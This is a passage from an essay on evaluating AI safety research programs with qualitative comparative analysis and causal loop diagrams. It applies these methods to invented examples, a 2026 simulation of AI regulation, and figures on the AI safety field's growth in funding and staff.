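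Splitting the mechanism into resource and reasoning, however, creates a new risk of confusing the mechanism with the program's activities, which Renmans warns against. *Finding meaning*, a study of how to get clinics to ask patients about social problems, comes close to this when it defines the resource half as "program strategies". An evaluator can avoid the confusion by rejecting any statement that has a resource but no reasoning. Dalkin and colleagues likewise insist that the two must appear together.

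They also argue that a mechanism operates by degrees, like a dimmer switch, rather than being either on or off. In their study, staff with more experience of illnesses other than cancer were less anxious about registering patients with those illnesses. Confidence in a safety benchmark probably also varies by degree. One team may run the benchmark once out of curiosity, another may publish the score with each new model, and a third may refuse to release a model that scores below a set threshold. An evaluator who recorded all three as "uptake" would miss most of the variation that needs explaining.

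## Qualitative comparative analysis of small sets of research programs

An evaluator who wants to know why some research is taken up often has one or two dozen cases and several conditions that may matter only in combination. That is too few cases for most statistical methods and too many to compare by eye. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for such situations in his 1987 book *The Comparative Method*.

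The evaluator chooses an outcome and a few conditions that might help produce it, then codes every case on each of them. In the crisp-set version, each code is 1 for present or 0 for absent. The fuzzy-set version allows values in between, so a developer that publishes a benchmark score with each model but never delays a release over it might get 0.66 for uptake.

The evaluator enters the codes in a truth table, which has one row for every possible combination of conditions and shows the outcome for the cases in each row. The evaluator then simplifies the table with Boolean algebra. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition makes no difference there, so the evaluator drops it. Repeating this step gives a short list of combinations, each of which is sufficient for the outcome. The conditions in these combinations are usually INUS conditions, like the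 short circuit in Mackie's house fire.

### Consistency and coverage

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if every case with the condition also has the outcome. It is necessary if every case with the outcome also has the condition. Real cases rarely fit either pattern perfectly, so Ragin proposed measures of how close they come in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006). If *x* is a case's score on a condition or recipe, *y* is its score on the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all cases, the measures are:

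| Claim | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| X is sufficient for Y | Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x* | Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y* |
| X is necessary for Y | Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y* | Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x* |

With crisp codes, Σ min(*x*, *y*) is the number of cases that have both the condition and the outcome. If 20 cases have a condition and 17 of them have the outcome, the condition's consistency as a sufficient condition is 17/20 = 0.85. Ragin thinks a claim of sufficiency becomes hard to defend when consistency is below about 0.75.

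Coverage measures how much a consistent pattern matters. Americans with excellent school records, rich parents and Ivy League degrees may all avoid poverty, but they are a tiny share of the people who do, so this combination of conditions would have perfect consistency but almost no coverage. Low coverage can also show that a necessary condition is trivial. As Ragin points out, nearly all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but milk drinkers vastly outnumber addicts.

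### An invented example

Suppose eight AI developers each had the chance to adopt a safety technique. They differ in whether their own staff took part in the research (A), whether regulation required the technique (R), and whether its cost was low (C), with one developer for each combination of these conditions.

| A | R | C | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
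| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four developers under regulation adopted the technique, whatever their values for A and C, so both of those drop out and R is a recipe by itself. The only other adopter had A and C without R. The developer with all three conditions also adopted, so R makes no difference when A and C are both present. The result is

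adoption = R or (A and C).

Both recipes have a consistency of 1.00. Regulation covers four of the five adopters (0.80), and staff participation with low cost covers two (0.40). The coverage figures add up to more than 1 because one developer fits both recipes.

Now suppose that regulators have demanded only cheap techniques, perhaps because developers lobbied hard against expensive ones. The two rows with R but without C are then empty, leaving no direct evidence about costly regulation. This problem is called limited diversity. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021), a study of why people adopt an encryption tool, briefly defines the three ways QCA offers of handling it.

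The conservative solution treats the empty rows as if adoption did not occur in them. Only three adopters are left, and their rows reduce to

adoption = (A and C) or (R and C).

The parsimonious solution lets the software assume whatever outcome in the empty rows gives the shortest formula. Here it assumes that costly regulation would have worked, which restores

adoption = R or (A and C).

For the intermediate solution, the evaluator states beforehand whether each condition should help or hinder the outcome, and the software makes only assumptions that fit those expectations. Most people would expect low cost to help adoption. Assuming that developers would adopt even a costly technique goes against that expectation, so C stays in the formula and the intermediate solution is the same as the conservative one.

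The two formulas suggest different policies. Low cost is part of both recipes in the conservative solution. It passes the test for a necessary condition because all three remaining adopters had it, although only three of the original five did. A funder who believed this formula would pay engineers to make safety techniques cheaper before supporting anyone who lobbies for regulation, while one who believed the parsimonious formula would think a legal requirement was enough. Both formulas fit the six remaining developers perfectly, so the choice between these policies depends on two developers that nobody observed.

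Ragin illustrates the problem with a smaller example, in which six countries have strong unions, strong left-wing parties and generous welfare states, and thirteen have neither strong left-wing parties nor generous welfare states. No country has strong left-wing parties and weak unions, so the data can't show whether strong left-wing parties are enough to produce a generous welfare state or also need strong unions.

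An evaluator could look at what happened when another industry, such as aviation, faced a costly safety requirement. That would be better than letting software fill in the answer, but it assumes that AI developers would respond as airlines did.

### Twenty climate research projects

Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister (2016), in *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake*, used QCA to study why policymakers took up some research projects but not others. The projects belonged to the Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN), which commissions research for decision-makers in developing countries. About 50 projects had finished. Of these, 20 had complete data, and ten of those 20 had led to uptake.

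The evaluators started with 13 conditions, dropped two that described the political environment because the results made no sense, and removed others that seemed to have no bearing on uptake. They reported three recipes, each with a consistency of 1.00:

| Recipe | Projects with uptake |
|---|---|
| Credible research, good communication, engagement with users, demand from users, influence on debates | 8 |
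| Credible research, close involvement in CDKN's other work, no clearly policy-relevant question | 1 |
| Credible research, good communication, a policy-relevant question, little influence on debates | 1 |

A project on heat waves in the Indian city of Ahmedabad shows how the main recipe could work. Officials had not realized how many people died in a 2010 heat wave until researchers gave the city government estimates. The city then became a partner in the research, adopted a Heat Action Plan in 2013 and set aside $100,000 for the first measures. The researchers therefore helped create the demand from users, and a funder who waited for officials to ask for research would have missed this project.

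Staff had expected two other conditions to matter: an earlier relationship between researchers and policymakers, and a plan for continuing after the grant. Neither appeared in any recipe. This is probably the most useful kind of result for funders, because it gives them reason to question criteria that applicants now spend time trying to meet.

The evidence for the recipes is weaker than a consistency of 1.00 suggests. Credibility looks necessary because all ten successful projects had it. But seven of the ten unsuccessful projects had it too, which gives a coverage of 10/17 ≈ 0.59. The case for necessity depends on the three projects that lacked credibility, all of which failed. If credibility made no difference, all three would still have failed about one time in ten.

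Empty rows in the truth table are a bigger problem. Leaving credibility aside, the three recipes use six conditions, which allow 64 combinations, and 20 projects can fill at most 20 of them. The parsimonious solution explains the eight main successes equally well by demand and communication, or by demand, engagement and influence. CDKN therefore can't use these data to decide whether to spend its next grant on better briefings or on more meetings with officials.

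Some of the coding also makes the main recipe partly true by definition. After a first analysis, Scholz and colleagues decided that their threshold for engagement was too low and raised it to the top score. One sign of a top score was that users asked for the project's outputs after it had ended, which is close to uptake itself. They set a low bar for the outcome, so a project could count as a success without any change in policy if its research was informing work that might still lead to one.

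Scholz and colleagues treat QCA as one piece of evidence among others and recommend it only to organizations that already collect most of the data it needs.

### Rows, thresholds and random data

The number of rows in the truth table doubles with each added condition. Three conditions give 8 rows, six give 64 and ten give 1,024. An evaluator who adds a condition to be thorough usually adds empty rows, so more of the answer depends on assumptions about them.

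Results can also change when a single code does. In the full invented example, take the developer that was under regulation but had neither staff participation nor low cost. Suppose it used the technique in one product out of five. An evaluator who codes this as adoption gets the original result, in which regulation is enough. If another evaluator codes it as non-adoption, the table reduces to

adoption = (A and R) or (A and C) or (R and C),

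so that any two conditions are enough and none is enough alone. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found that exploratory use of the method can be badly misleading if researchers ignore errors of this kind.

QCA encourages evaluators to go back to their cases, which gives them a lot of freedom over codes. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Rigor of Case-Based Causal Analysis* describes how a team used crisp-set QCA on 16 cases of carbon finance. At three steps of the team's theory, cases with the same conditions had different outcomes. The team resolved every contradiction by reconsidering ratings or the definition of a variable. This is good practice when the team has misread a case, but a team that rechecks only the codes that conflict will end up with fewer contradictions in its table whether or not its theory is right.

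The most damaging criticism of QCA is that it finds patterns in noise. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (Lucas and Szatrowski, 2014) tested the method on artificial data and rejected it. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing quotes its verdict that QCA is "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions", but also mentions a notorious mistake in the paper's first simulation.

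The invented example shows why they were worried. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the eight developers adopts the technique. Each row has only one developer, so no two cases can contradict each other, and QCA will produce a formula with perfect consistency and coverage unless all eight tosses come up "no". In about 15 percent of such trials, at least one of the three conditions will appear sufficient by itself. A perfect score is therefore very weak evidence when most rows contain a single case.

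### Replies and robustness checks

Ragin replied to Lucas and Szatrowski in the same journal, but his 2006 paper already contained much of a defender's answer. He wrote that "Causal connections are not inherent in data" and that consistency is only one piece of the evidence a researcher needs. He also warned against trusting perfect scores from a few cases. Three countries out of three may well fit a pattern by chance, because a pattern that really holds 65 percent of the time would produce that result more than one time in four. Ragin considers 17 out of 20 more convincing, although its consistency is lower.

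Olsen (2014) made a stronger objection in *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*. She reproduced some of Lucas and Szatrowski's results with the standard software but denied that they counted against QCA. Researchers are supposed to interpret the formula using what they know about the cases, and nobody can know anything further about made-up cases.

Knowledge of the cases does help, since someone who has read a developer's internal documents may be able to reject a recipe that arose by chance. But Olsen's argument would also protect the method from almost any test. Nobody knows the true causes in real data for certain, so only artificial data can show how often the procedure recovers them. Baumgartner and Thiem, in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, agree that such tests need artificial data, but argue that every earlier attempt was defective, which would include Lucas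 and Szatrowski's.

An evaluator can check whether a result depends on the coding thresholds by rerunning the analysis with different ones. *ThSQCA* (2026) presents software that does this automatically. In its sample data, the analysis produces the same formula when the outcome threshold is 6 or 7, but no solution at 8. A reader who saw only the result for 7 would not know that raising the threshold by one point eliminates it.

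*The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) proposes checking for chance patterns by running QCA many times on random data with the same number of cases and similar distributions. If random data often produce a result like the real one, the evaluator should give the real result little weight. Ragin's *QCA Research Notes* (2024) has a chapter on documenting how researchers set their codes, so that others can question them.

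For empty rows, the usual advice is to report all three solutions and defend each assumption that separates them. Specialists still disagree about which assumptions are acceptable. Schneider and Wagemann proposed a revised procedure because they found Ragin's standard one problematic, but Cooper and Glaesser argue in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* that the revision also has problematic consequences.

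### Could a funder use it on alignment programs?

There is no well-known QCA of alignment research programs, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. There are too few leading developers to serve as the cases, but a foundation could use its grants. With 30 completed grants and four conditions, the truth table would have 16 rows and an average of nearly two grants per row. The grants would not be spread evenly, so several rows would probably be empty.

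Cases in this field would not be independent, because a handful of developers make nearly all the adoption decisions. If one company that tends to hire its collaborators accounts for ten of the adoptions, staff participation will look important mainly because of that company's habits. The evaluator could repeat the analysis without each developer in turn to see whether the same combinations of conditions still lead to adoption.

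Secrecy is harder to deal with, because QCA cannot use a case with a missing code and developers often don't disclose how they train their models. Dropping those grants would bias the analysis toward companies that talk openly about safety, while coding silence as non-adoption would miscode companies that use the research without saying so. Running the analysis both ways would at least show how much the results depend on this choice.

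A foundation that tries QCA should set its codes and thresholds before it looks up which grants succeeded, then test the recipes on later grants. CDKN expected to add 15 to 20 projects to its analysis each year, and *Consecutive QCA for configurational theorizing* (Krupnik et al., 2023) applied QCA repeatedly to R&D subsidies. Correctly predicting which of the next 15 grants would lead to adoption would be much stronger evidence for a recipe than perfectly fitting the 30 grants it came from.

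## Causal loop diagrams and the simulations built from them

A truth table records each condition once, so it can't show a result changing the conditions that produced it. In the Ahmedabad heat wave project, for example, early findings helped create demand, which then helped later research reach policy. A causal loop diagram can show this. Like a logic model, it joins variables with arrows, but a chain of arrows can lead back to the variable where it began.

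Causal loop diagrams come from system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the late 1950s for simulating how quantities change over time. Modelers first used the diagrams mainly to explain finished simulations, but many evaluators now draw them without simulating anything.

### Polarity, loops and delays

Each arrow has a polarity, written as a plus or minus sign. A plus sign means that raising the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that raising the first makes the second lower, whether or not that is a good thing.

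A loop is a closed chain of arrows. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest increases a savings balance and the larger balance earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links (including zero) and balancing if it has an odd number, because each negative link reverses the direction of a change and two reversals cancel out.

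In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker, John Sterman of MIT calls counting negative links "the fast way" to determine a loop's polarity. He prefers to imagine a small change in one variable and follow its effect around the loop, because people easily mislabel a link or miscount.

A delay is the time between a change in a cause and its effect. Modelers write "delay" on the arrow or draw short lines across it. In the second part of his article for The Systems Thinker, Sterman writes that delays give a system inertia, can make it oscillate, and are often why a policy's early effects differ from its later ones.

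### A loop that a logic model leaves out

Suppose a foundation pays for 12 testers to look for faults in AI models that are already in use. A logic model would run from more testers to fewer faults to fewer public incidents, and stop there. A loop diagram has the same three variables and one more arrow:

- testers → faults (−)
- faults → incidents (+)
- incidents → testers (+)

The last arrow is there because incidents embarrass developers, who respond by hiring testers. The loop has one negative link, so it is balancing. When the foundation's testers reduce the number of incidents, developers feel less pressure and cut back on their own testers.

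Let each tester prevent half an incident a year, and let developers employ one tester fewer for every incident prevented in the previous year. The logic model predicts six fewer incidents a year. With the loop, the result changes from year to year:

| Year | Testers cut by developers | Net extra testers | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
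| 4 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Eventually | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The logic model is right only for the first year. An evaluator in the second year would report half the effect reported by one in the first, and neither figure matches the lasting effect. The foundation has also ended up paying for four testers whom developers would have employed anyway.

Sterman advises modelers to make the goal of every balancing loop explicit. Here the goal is the number of incidents that developers are willing to tolerate. The foundation might therefore do better to support a measure that lowers this number, such as a law that fines developers for each incident, than to keep adding testers whose effect developers partly offset.

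He also recommends separating actual conditions from perceived ones. Developers respond to the incidents they hear about, and testers who publish their findings may reveal more incidents. The extra publicity could lead developers to hire testers rather than cut them, and the table would then understate the grant's benefit.

### Sizes, rates and stocks

The signs in the diagram don't include the numbers in the table. If developers cut three testers for every prevented incident, the diagram would be the same, but the yearly swings would grow until something outside the diagram stopped them. Binder, Vox and colleagues point out in *Developing System Dynamics Models from Causal Loop Diagrams* that a causal loop diagram doesn't contain enough information to determine a single model. People who turn one into a simulation have to supply the rest from what they know about the case.

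This matters most when a diagram has loops of both kinds, because the signs don't show which loop is stronger. *First Steps in Formalising Qualitative Systems Dynamics* (Smith, 2000) describes analysis of such diagrams without numbers as often "extremely vague".

A plain loop diagram also does not distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub or the number of trained researchers. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as the water coming through the tap or the number of researchers who finish training each year. Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* lists the lack of this distinction as one of the diagrams' most important limitations. Stocks give a system inertia and memory, and they create delays because they take time to fill and drain.

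### Richardson's critique of the signs

Leaving out stocks can also make the signs misleading. George Richardson, a system dynamics scholar, criticized the usual definitions of polarity in a 1976 paper that was published in a journal in 1986. He restated the criticism in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997) because the problem had returned in a new notation, in which many people labeled arrows "S" if two variables change in the same direction and "O" if they change in opposite directions.

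His example is an epidemic in which nobody recovers. New infections move people from the susceptible population to the sick population. In the popular notation, the arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people gets an "S", and the arrow to the number of susceptible people gets an "O". If 100 people catch the disease one week and 60 the next, the second week adds 60 sick people and removes 60 susceptible ones. But the infection rate has fallen, so the labels imply that the number of sick people should fall and the number of susceptible people should rise. Both labels are wrong because the infection rate is a flow, which keeps adding to one stock and draining the other even as it slows.

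In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht gives a shorter example, which he credits to Richardson. A higher birth rate makes a population grow, but a lower one doesn't by itself make it shrink.

This problem is common because, as Richardson points out, every loop in a system dynamics model must contain a stock, so at least one arrow in each loop is a flow that adds to a stock or subtracts from it. He recommends plus and minus signs because people can read them as "adds to" and "subtracts from" where a flow feeds a stock, and he likes to draw boxes around the stocks. The definition of polarity above, which compares the result with what would otherwise have happened, also gives correct answers, but he thinks it hides the real issue, that some variables accumulate.

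An evaluator could make the same mistake in the testing example, where the stock is the number of faults in released models. Suppose developers add 40 faults a month and testers remove 20. If the grant pays for new testers who raise removals to 30, the total still grows by 10 a month. An evaluator who expected the total to fall would report that the grant had failed, although the total would have grown twice as fast without it.

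Schaffernicht concludes that only experienced modelers should use causal loop diagrams and that teachers should drop them. His business students strongly preferred the simple, flawed definition to the correct one, so the risk of confusion is real. But a complete ban would deprive evaluators of a quick way to notice feedback. Evaluators could probably avoid the confusion by marking the stocks and explaining how they fill and drain before anyone draws conclusions from the signs.

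### The 2026 AI Safety Camp model

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, an online program where small groups work on AI safety projects, built a simulation to explore whether regulation can restrain AI development. The team intended it mainly for activist organizations and policymakers, who can adjust some of its settings and see what changes.

The team first tried building directly in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool, but produced detailed parts that didn't fit together. It made progress after writing short "causal stories" in plain English about the feedback it thought important. Some members then checked the stories against published research while others turned them into maps, which the team converted into stocks, flows and formulas. When a formula was hard to write, or the simulation produced something unreasonable, the team took this as a sign of a gap in its understanding and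 went back to the research.

To keep the model small, the team included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop from one of the stories. It also put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The team modeled harmful incidents as a smooth rate, although real ones occur unpredictably and a single scandal can change public opinion.

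The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains the technology and the market, the middle layer contains present harms and expected future harms, and the top layer contains the politics that turn concern about harm into regulation. An arrow runs from regulation back down to AI development.

Several loops run through these layers:

- More capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI and attracts investment.
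- More capable AI also gives safety researchers better tools, though it increases the power of the systems they are trying to control.
- Harm from AI angers the public, which leads to regulation that slows development.
- Growth makes the economy depend on AI and pays for lobbying against regulation, which allows more growth.

A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of negative links and reinforcing if it has an even number. The loop through public anger has one negative link, from regulation to development, so it is balancing. The lobbying loop has two, because lobbying reduces regulation and regulation reduces growth. That makes it reinforcing, even though it consists largely of people obstructing one another.

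In one of the team's causal stories, voluntary commitments make binding rules seem less necessary and so delay them. If that is right, research that helped produce the frontier safety policies may have slowed regulation. But California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, which suggests that the commitments also gave legislators something to copy. When the sign of a link is unclear, Sterman advises looking for more than one causal path and drawing each separately. A higher price, for example, raises the revenue from each sale but usually reduces the number of sales. An evaluator could draw one path from voluntary commitments to regulation through complacency and another through legislators who copy existing practice.

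### What the team found, and a test it did not run

The team's main finding is that the path from a new AI capability to regulation has many steps, each of which adds delay and somewhat weakens the effect. An incident has to become known, worry people, put pressure on politicians, and produce a law. The team therefore sees great value in anything that shortens or skips a step. Transparency laws, which may seem weak, could be important if they helped governments respond to incidents sooner.

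It gives even more weight to steps that add force, such as a public reaction stronger than the incident alone would seem to justify, or politicians who act before voters demand it. The model differs most here from the arithmetic of a logic model, in which a probability can't exceed 1. If five steps each pass on 80 percent of the pressure, only 33 percent gets through, but if one of them doubles the pressure instead, 82 percent does.

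The team did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would have varied the settings across reasonable ranges to see whether the results held. It cited lack of time and the limits of its software, and acknowledged that results that depend on precise settings would be a sign of error in the model. Without this analysis, there is little reason to accept the team's suggestion that transparency and a fast response to incidents are among the most powerful things governments can change. With equally defensible settings, lobbying rules or public opinion might come first.

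### Capacity and its limiter

The team also made a much smaller model of a self-reinforcing capacity and a limiter that lags behind it and grows in response to the gap. Capacity eventually levels off if the gap feeds the limiter faster than capacity accelerates. It grows linearly if the two rates are equal, and exponentially if the limiter's rate is lower.

The following equations are a reconstruction. They behave as the team describes, though its own formulas may be different. Let *C* be capacity, *L* the limiter and *g* = *C* − *L* the gap between them. Then

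d*C*/d*t* = *a*·*g* and d*L*/d*t* = *b*·*g*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d*g*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*)·*g*.

If *a* exceeds *b*, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows by a constant amount each year. If *b* exceeds *a*, the gap shrinks toward zero and capacity levels off at

*C*₀ + *a*·*g*₀ / (*b* − *a*),

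where *C*₀ and *g*₀ are the starting values. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3 and both starting values equal to 1, capacity levels off at 1 + 0.2/0.1 = 3.

These equations also show why the missing sensitivity analysis matters. Keep everything else the same and change only *b*, the limiter's rate:

| *b* | Capacity after 10 years | Eventual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 2.26 | 3 |
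| 0.21 | 2.90 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 3.00 | No limit |
| 0.19 | 3.10 | No limit |

After ten years, capacity that will level off at 21 looks almost the same as capacity that will never level off. The rate at which worry about AI becomes regulation has no agreed unit, and nobody can measure it to within 0.01. A policymaker therefore can't use the model to tell whether real capacity will level off.

In these equations, which assume that the limiter responds immediately, everything except the ratio of the two rates affects only the timing and the final level, as the team says. If the limiter instead responds to the gap as it was five years earlier, capacity no longer levels off at rates of 0.2 and 0.3. Capacity and the limiter overshoot each other in growing swings. A government that would react strongly enough may still fail if it reacts too late, which fits the team's emphasis on delay better than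 its rule about the ratio does.

### False precision

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting numbers on poorly understood ideas makes guesses look like knowledge. A modeler might set "public grievance" to 0.4 in a simulation although no one has measured it, and the smooth curve that results doesn't show that the value was a guess.

The team replied that its experience was the opposite. Assumptions that had seemed harmless in conversation became uncomfortable once written as formulas, and the team's list of known unknowns grew. The team treats the causal structure as the main product and uses the simulated curves mostly to check consistency.

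The reply is convincing about the people who build a model, because anyone who has to choose a value for *b* soon finds out that they have no idea what it is. It is less convincing about the people who use the model, because they see the chosen number without the argument that preceded it. The team put some of the formulas in background code to keep the diagram readable. Its documentation describes the settings in detail, but a busy policymaker will probably move the sliders without reading it. The team could convey some of its uncertainty by showing a range of curves for each setting instead of a single line.

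The way the team checked its work is a more serious weakness. When a result seemed implausible, the team reconsidered the logic that had produced it. This can usefully reveal that someone's beliefs about the parts contradict their beliefs about the whole. But after enough revisions, the model will produce what its builders already thought plausible, so its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right.

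Schaffernicht reports that system dynamics specialists have argued over whether simulation is always worthwhile. An evaluator judging a grant can often tell from the diagram alone which feedback to investigate. In the testing example, the evaluator could ask developers for several years of testing budgets and check whether they cut spending after incidents fell. If they didn't, the arrow from incidents to testers is wrong, and the logic model's figure of six may be about right. A simulation of AI governance needs a harder test. Its builders could set every value using events up to the end of one year, publish the model's forecast of incidents and new laws for the next two years, and leave the formulas unchanged until the results are in.

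## Feedback among funding, talent and credibility in the growth of AI safety

AI safety had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. This growth could be explained by a reinforcing loop in which good results make a field credible, credibility brings money and recruits, and the recruits produce more results. If so, a grant may matter more for the people and money it later attracts than for the papers it pays for.

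Several balancing loops could slow the growth:

- Newcomers need supervision, so as their number rises, experienced researchers have less time for each.
- AI developers hire people whom independent groups have trained, which leaves those groups with fewer people to train the next ones.
- A few donors supply most of the money, so each new group leaves less for the others.
- Influence creates opponents, who try to discredit the field or reverse its policies.

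The Systemic Design Framework for AI Safety Field-Building (SyDFAIS), which appeared in January 2025, is meant to help planners account for loops like these. In its seven steps, planners map the organizations in the field, learn how they influence one another, work out why the field behaves as it does, agree on the future they want, look for ways to intervene, plan the change, and help it last. They consider feedback loops in the third step. One example runs from research output to funding and back to research. In another, media coverage alarms the public, governments respond hastily, and useful safety work suffers.

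The sixth step of the SyDFAIS framework returns to a linear logic model, so the feedback loops that planners drew may be left out of the plan. The paper illustrates the framework with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and reports finding no analysis of how well the underlying design method works in different fields. SyDFAIS is useful as a list of questions, but its users still have to find out whether the links they draw are real.

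### People and money

In September 2025 one analyst counted about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from the analyst's estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. The 2025 count covers staff at 115 organizations and has errors in both directions. It listed ten technical staff at one university center, where an employee said there were about 18, and 25 staff at another, where an employee said perhaps a quarter worked on relevant topics.

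The count is also hard to reconcile with a statement by 80,000 Hours that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now have full-time AI safety jobs. If both figures were right, those students would make up about nine-tenths of the field. The 80,000 Hours figure probably includes jobs that the analyst left out, and the field is probably larger than 1,100 people.

People may join AI safety for reasons other than its research results. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest donor, surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60 percent named a particular field-building project among the main influences on their choice of career. Donors pay for such projects, so the survey is better evidence that money brings in recruits than that good results do. The survey also left out people who encountered the same projects but chose other careers.

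The latest funding estimates come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund updated on November 1:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
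| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but they count some money twice because donors give through one another. The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient Giving also overstates its AI safety funding because it covers catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its grants in this area.

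On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 percent in 2026. The field's dependence on it will fall by less than that suggests, because Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's longtime backer, is funding $34 million, about as much as the whole fund recommended in 2025.

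Credibility seems to have brought in few new donors. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly persuaded of the cause. The rise in giving may therefore have more to do with how worried or rich existing donors are than with how good the research is.

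### Whether money leads research or follows it

A dataset published in 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. Its comparison of grants in each direction with the number of papers matching certain keywords found that money and research attention rarely arrive together.

Grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications. Funding also came first in AI control, which develops ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. In evaluations, the work came before the funding. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude by 2024, but the dataset has no itemized grants for evaluations before that year, and about $97 million since. Someone could cite governance to argue that grants create research, or evaluations to argue that donors follow fashion.

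Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most striking case, with 37 times as many papers as the field's average would predict from its $1 million in grants. But the dataset counts investment separately from grants, and the interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from investors. Including that investment would lower the factor from 37 to slightly below 1. Anthropic also pays interpretability researchers salaries, which are not grants. So the gap mostly reflects who pays for interpretability research.

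The dataset's event counts partly reflect how thoroughly the author searched. Excluding grants, the dataset lists 82 events from 2024 to mid-2026 and only five from 2005 to 2012, but the author acknowledges searching recent years in much more detail. The same problem affects the number of new organizations, which falls from 24 in 2024 to seven in 2025.

Paper counts are better, though still rough. A combined search that counts each safety paper once finds 427 from 2022 and 3,813 from 2025, an increase of about ninefold, while the technical headcount doubled. Either much safety research now happens outside the organizations on the analyst's list, or many researchers have begun to describe ordinary work as safety research.

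Research can also leave the field of AI safety when it succeeds. Papers on human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the technique became a standard part of training. Most people writing these papers probably don't consider themselves safety researchers, so the growth may have brought AI safety little money or talent.

### The FTX collapse and the arrival of governments

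The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became an important donor to AI safety within months, giving at least $18.7 million between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money.

A reinforcing loop can run backwards, with less money leading to fewer researchers and fewer results. This didn't happen to the field as a whole after FTX's bankruptcy. The number of safety papers doubled to 890 in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving from $18 million to either $33 million or $42 million, depending on the source. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and the resulting surge of interest may have hidden the damage.

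The drop in funding probably affected some groups more than others. Redwood Research got $17.3 million from FTX and Open Philanthropy in 2022 but only $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Some of the 2022 money may have been for later years, and Redwood still set out its research agenda on AI control in 2023.

The dataset's stated conclusion is that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This can only refer to yearly totals, because the dataset's grants add up to $339 million from governments, including $159 million from the British institute that tests AI models, and $415 million from philanthropic donors. Manifund's figures contradict even the yearly claim, since Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025 alone than all the governments in the dataset combined. Some of the government figures are also budgets for four or five years.

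Public money makes the field less dependent on one couple, but it also exposes the field to politics. In January 2025 the new American administration repealed its predecessor's executive order on AI. That year the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. This may be evidence of a backlash, though the change of government is enough to explain the repeal. 80,000 Hours reports a view that the field has slowed political coordination by associating AI safety with liberal politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. Neither the name changes nor these opinions show how much support the field has lost because of its growth.

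### A field short of mentors

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Twenty of them can each mentor two newcomers a year, ten people leave each year, and donors can fund 60 hires. The field can train only 40 people, so it ends the year with 100 + 40 − 10 = 130 researchers and a third of the hiring money unspent.

| | Places with a mentor | Hires donors can pay for | Newcomers | Researchers after a year |
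|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 60 | 40 | 130 |
| Twice the money | 40 | 120 | 40 | 130 |
| Twice the mentoring | 80 | 60 | 60 | 150 |
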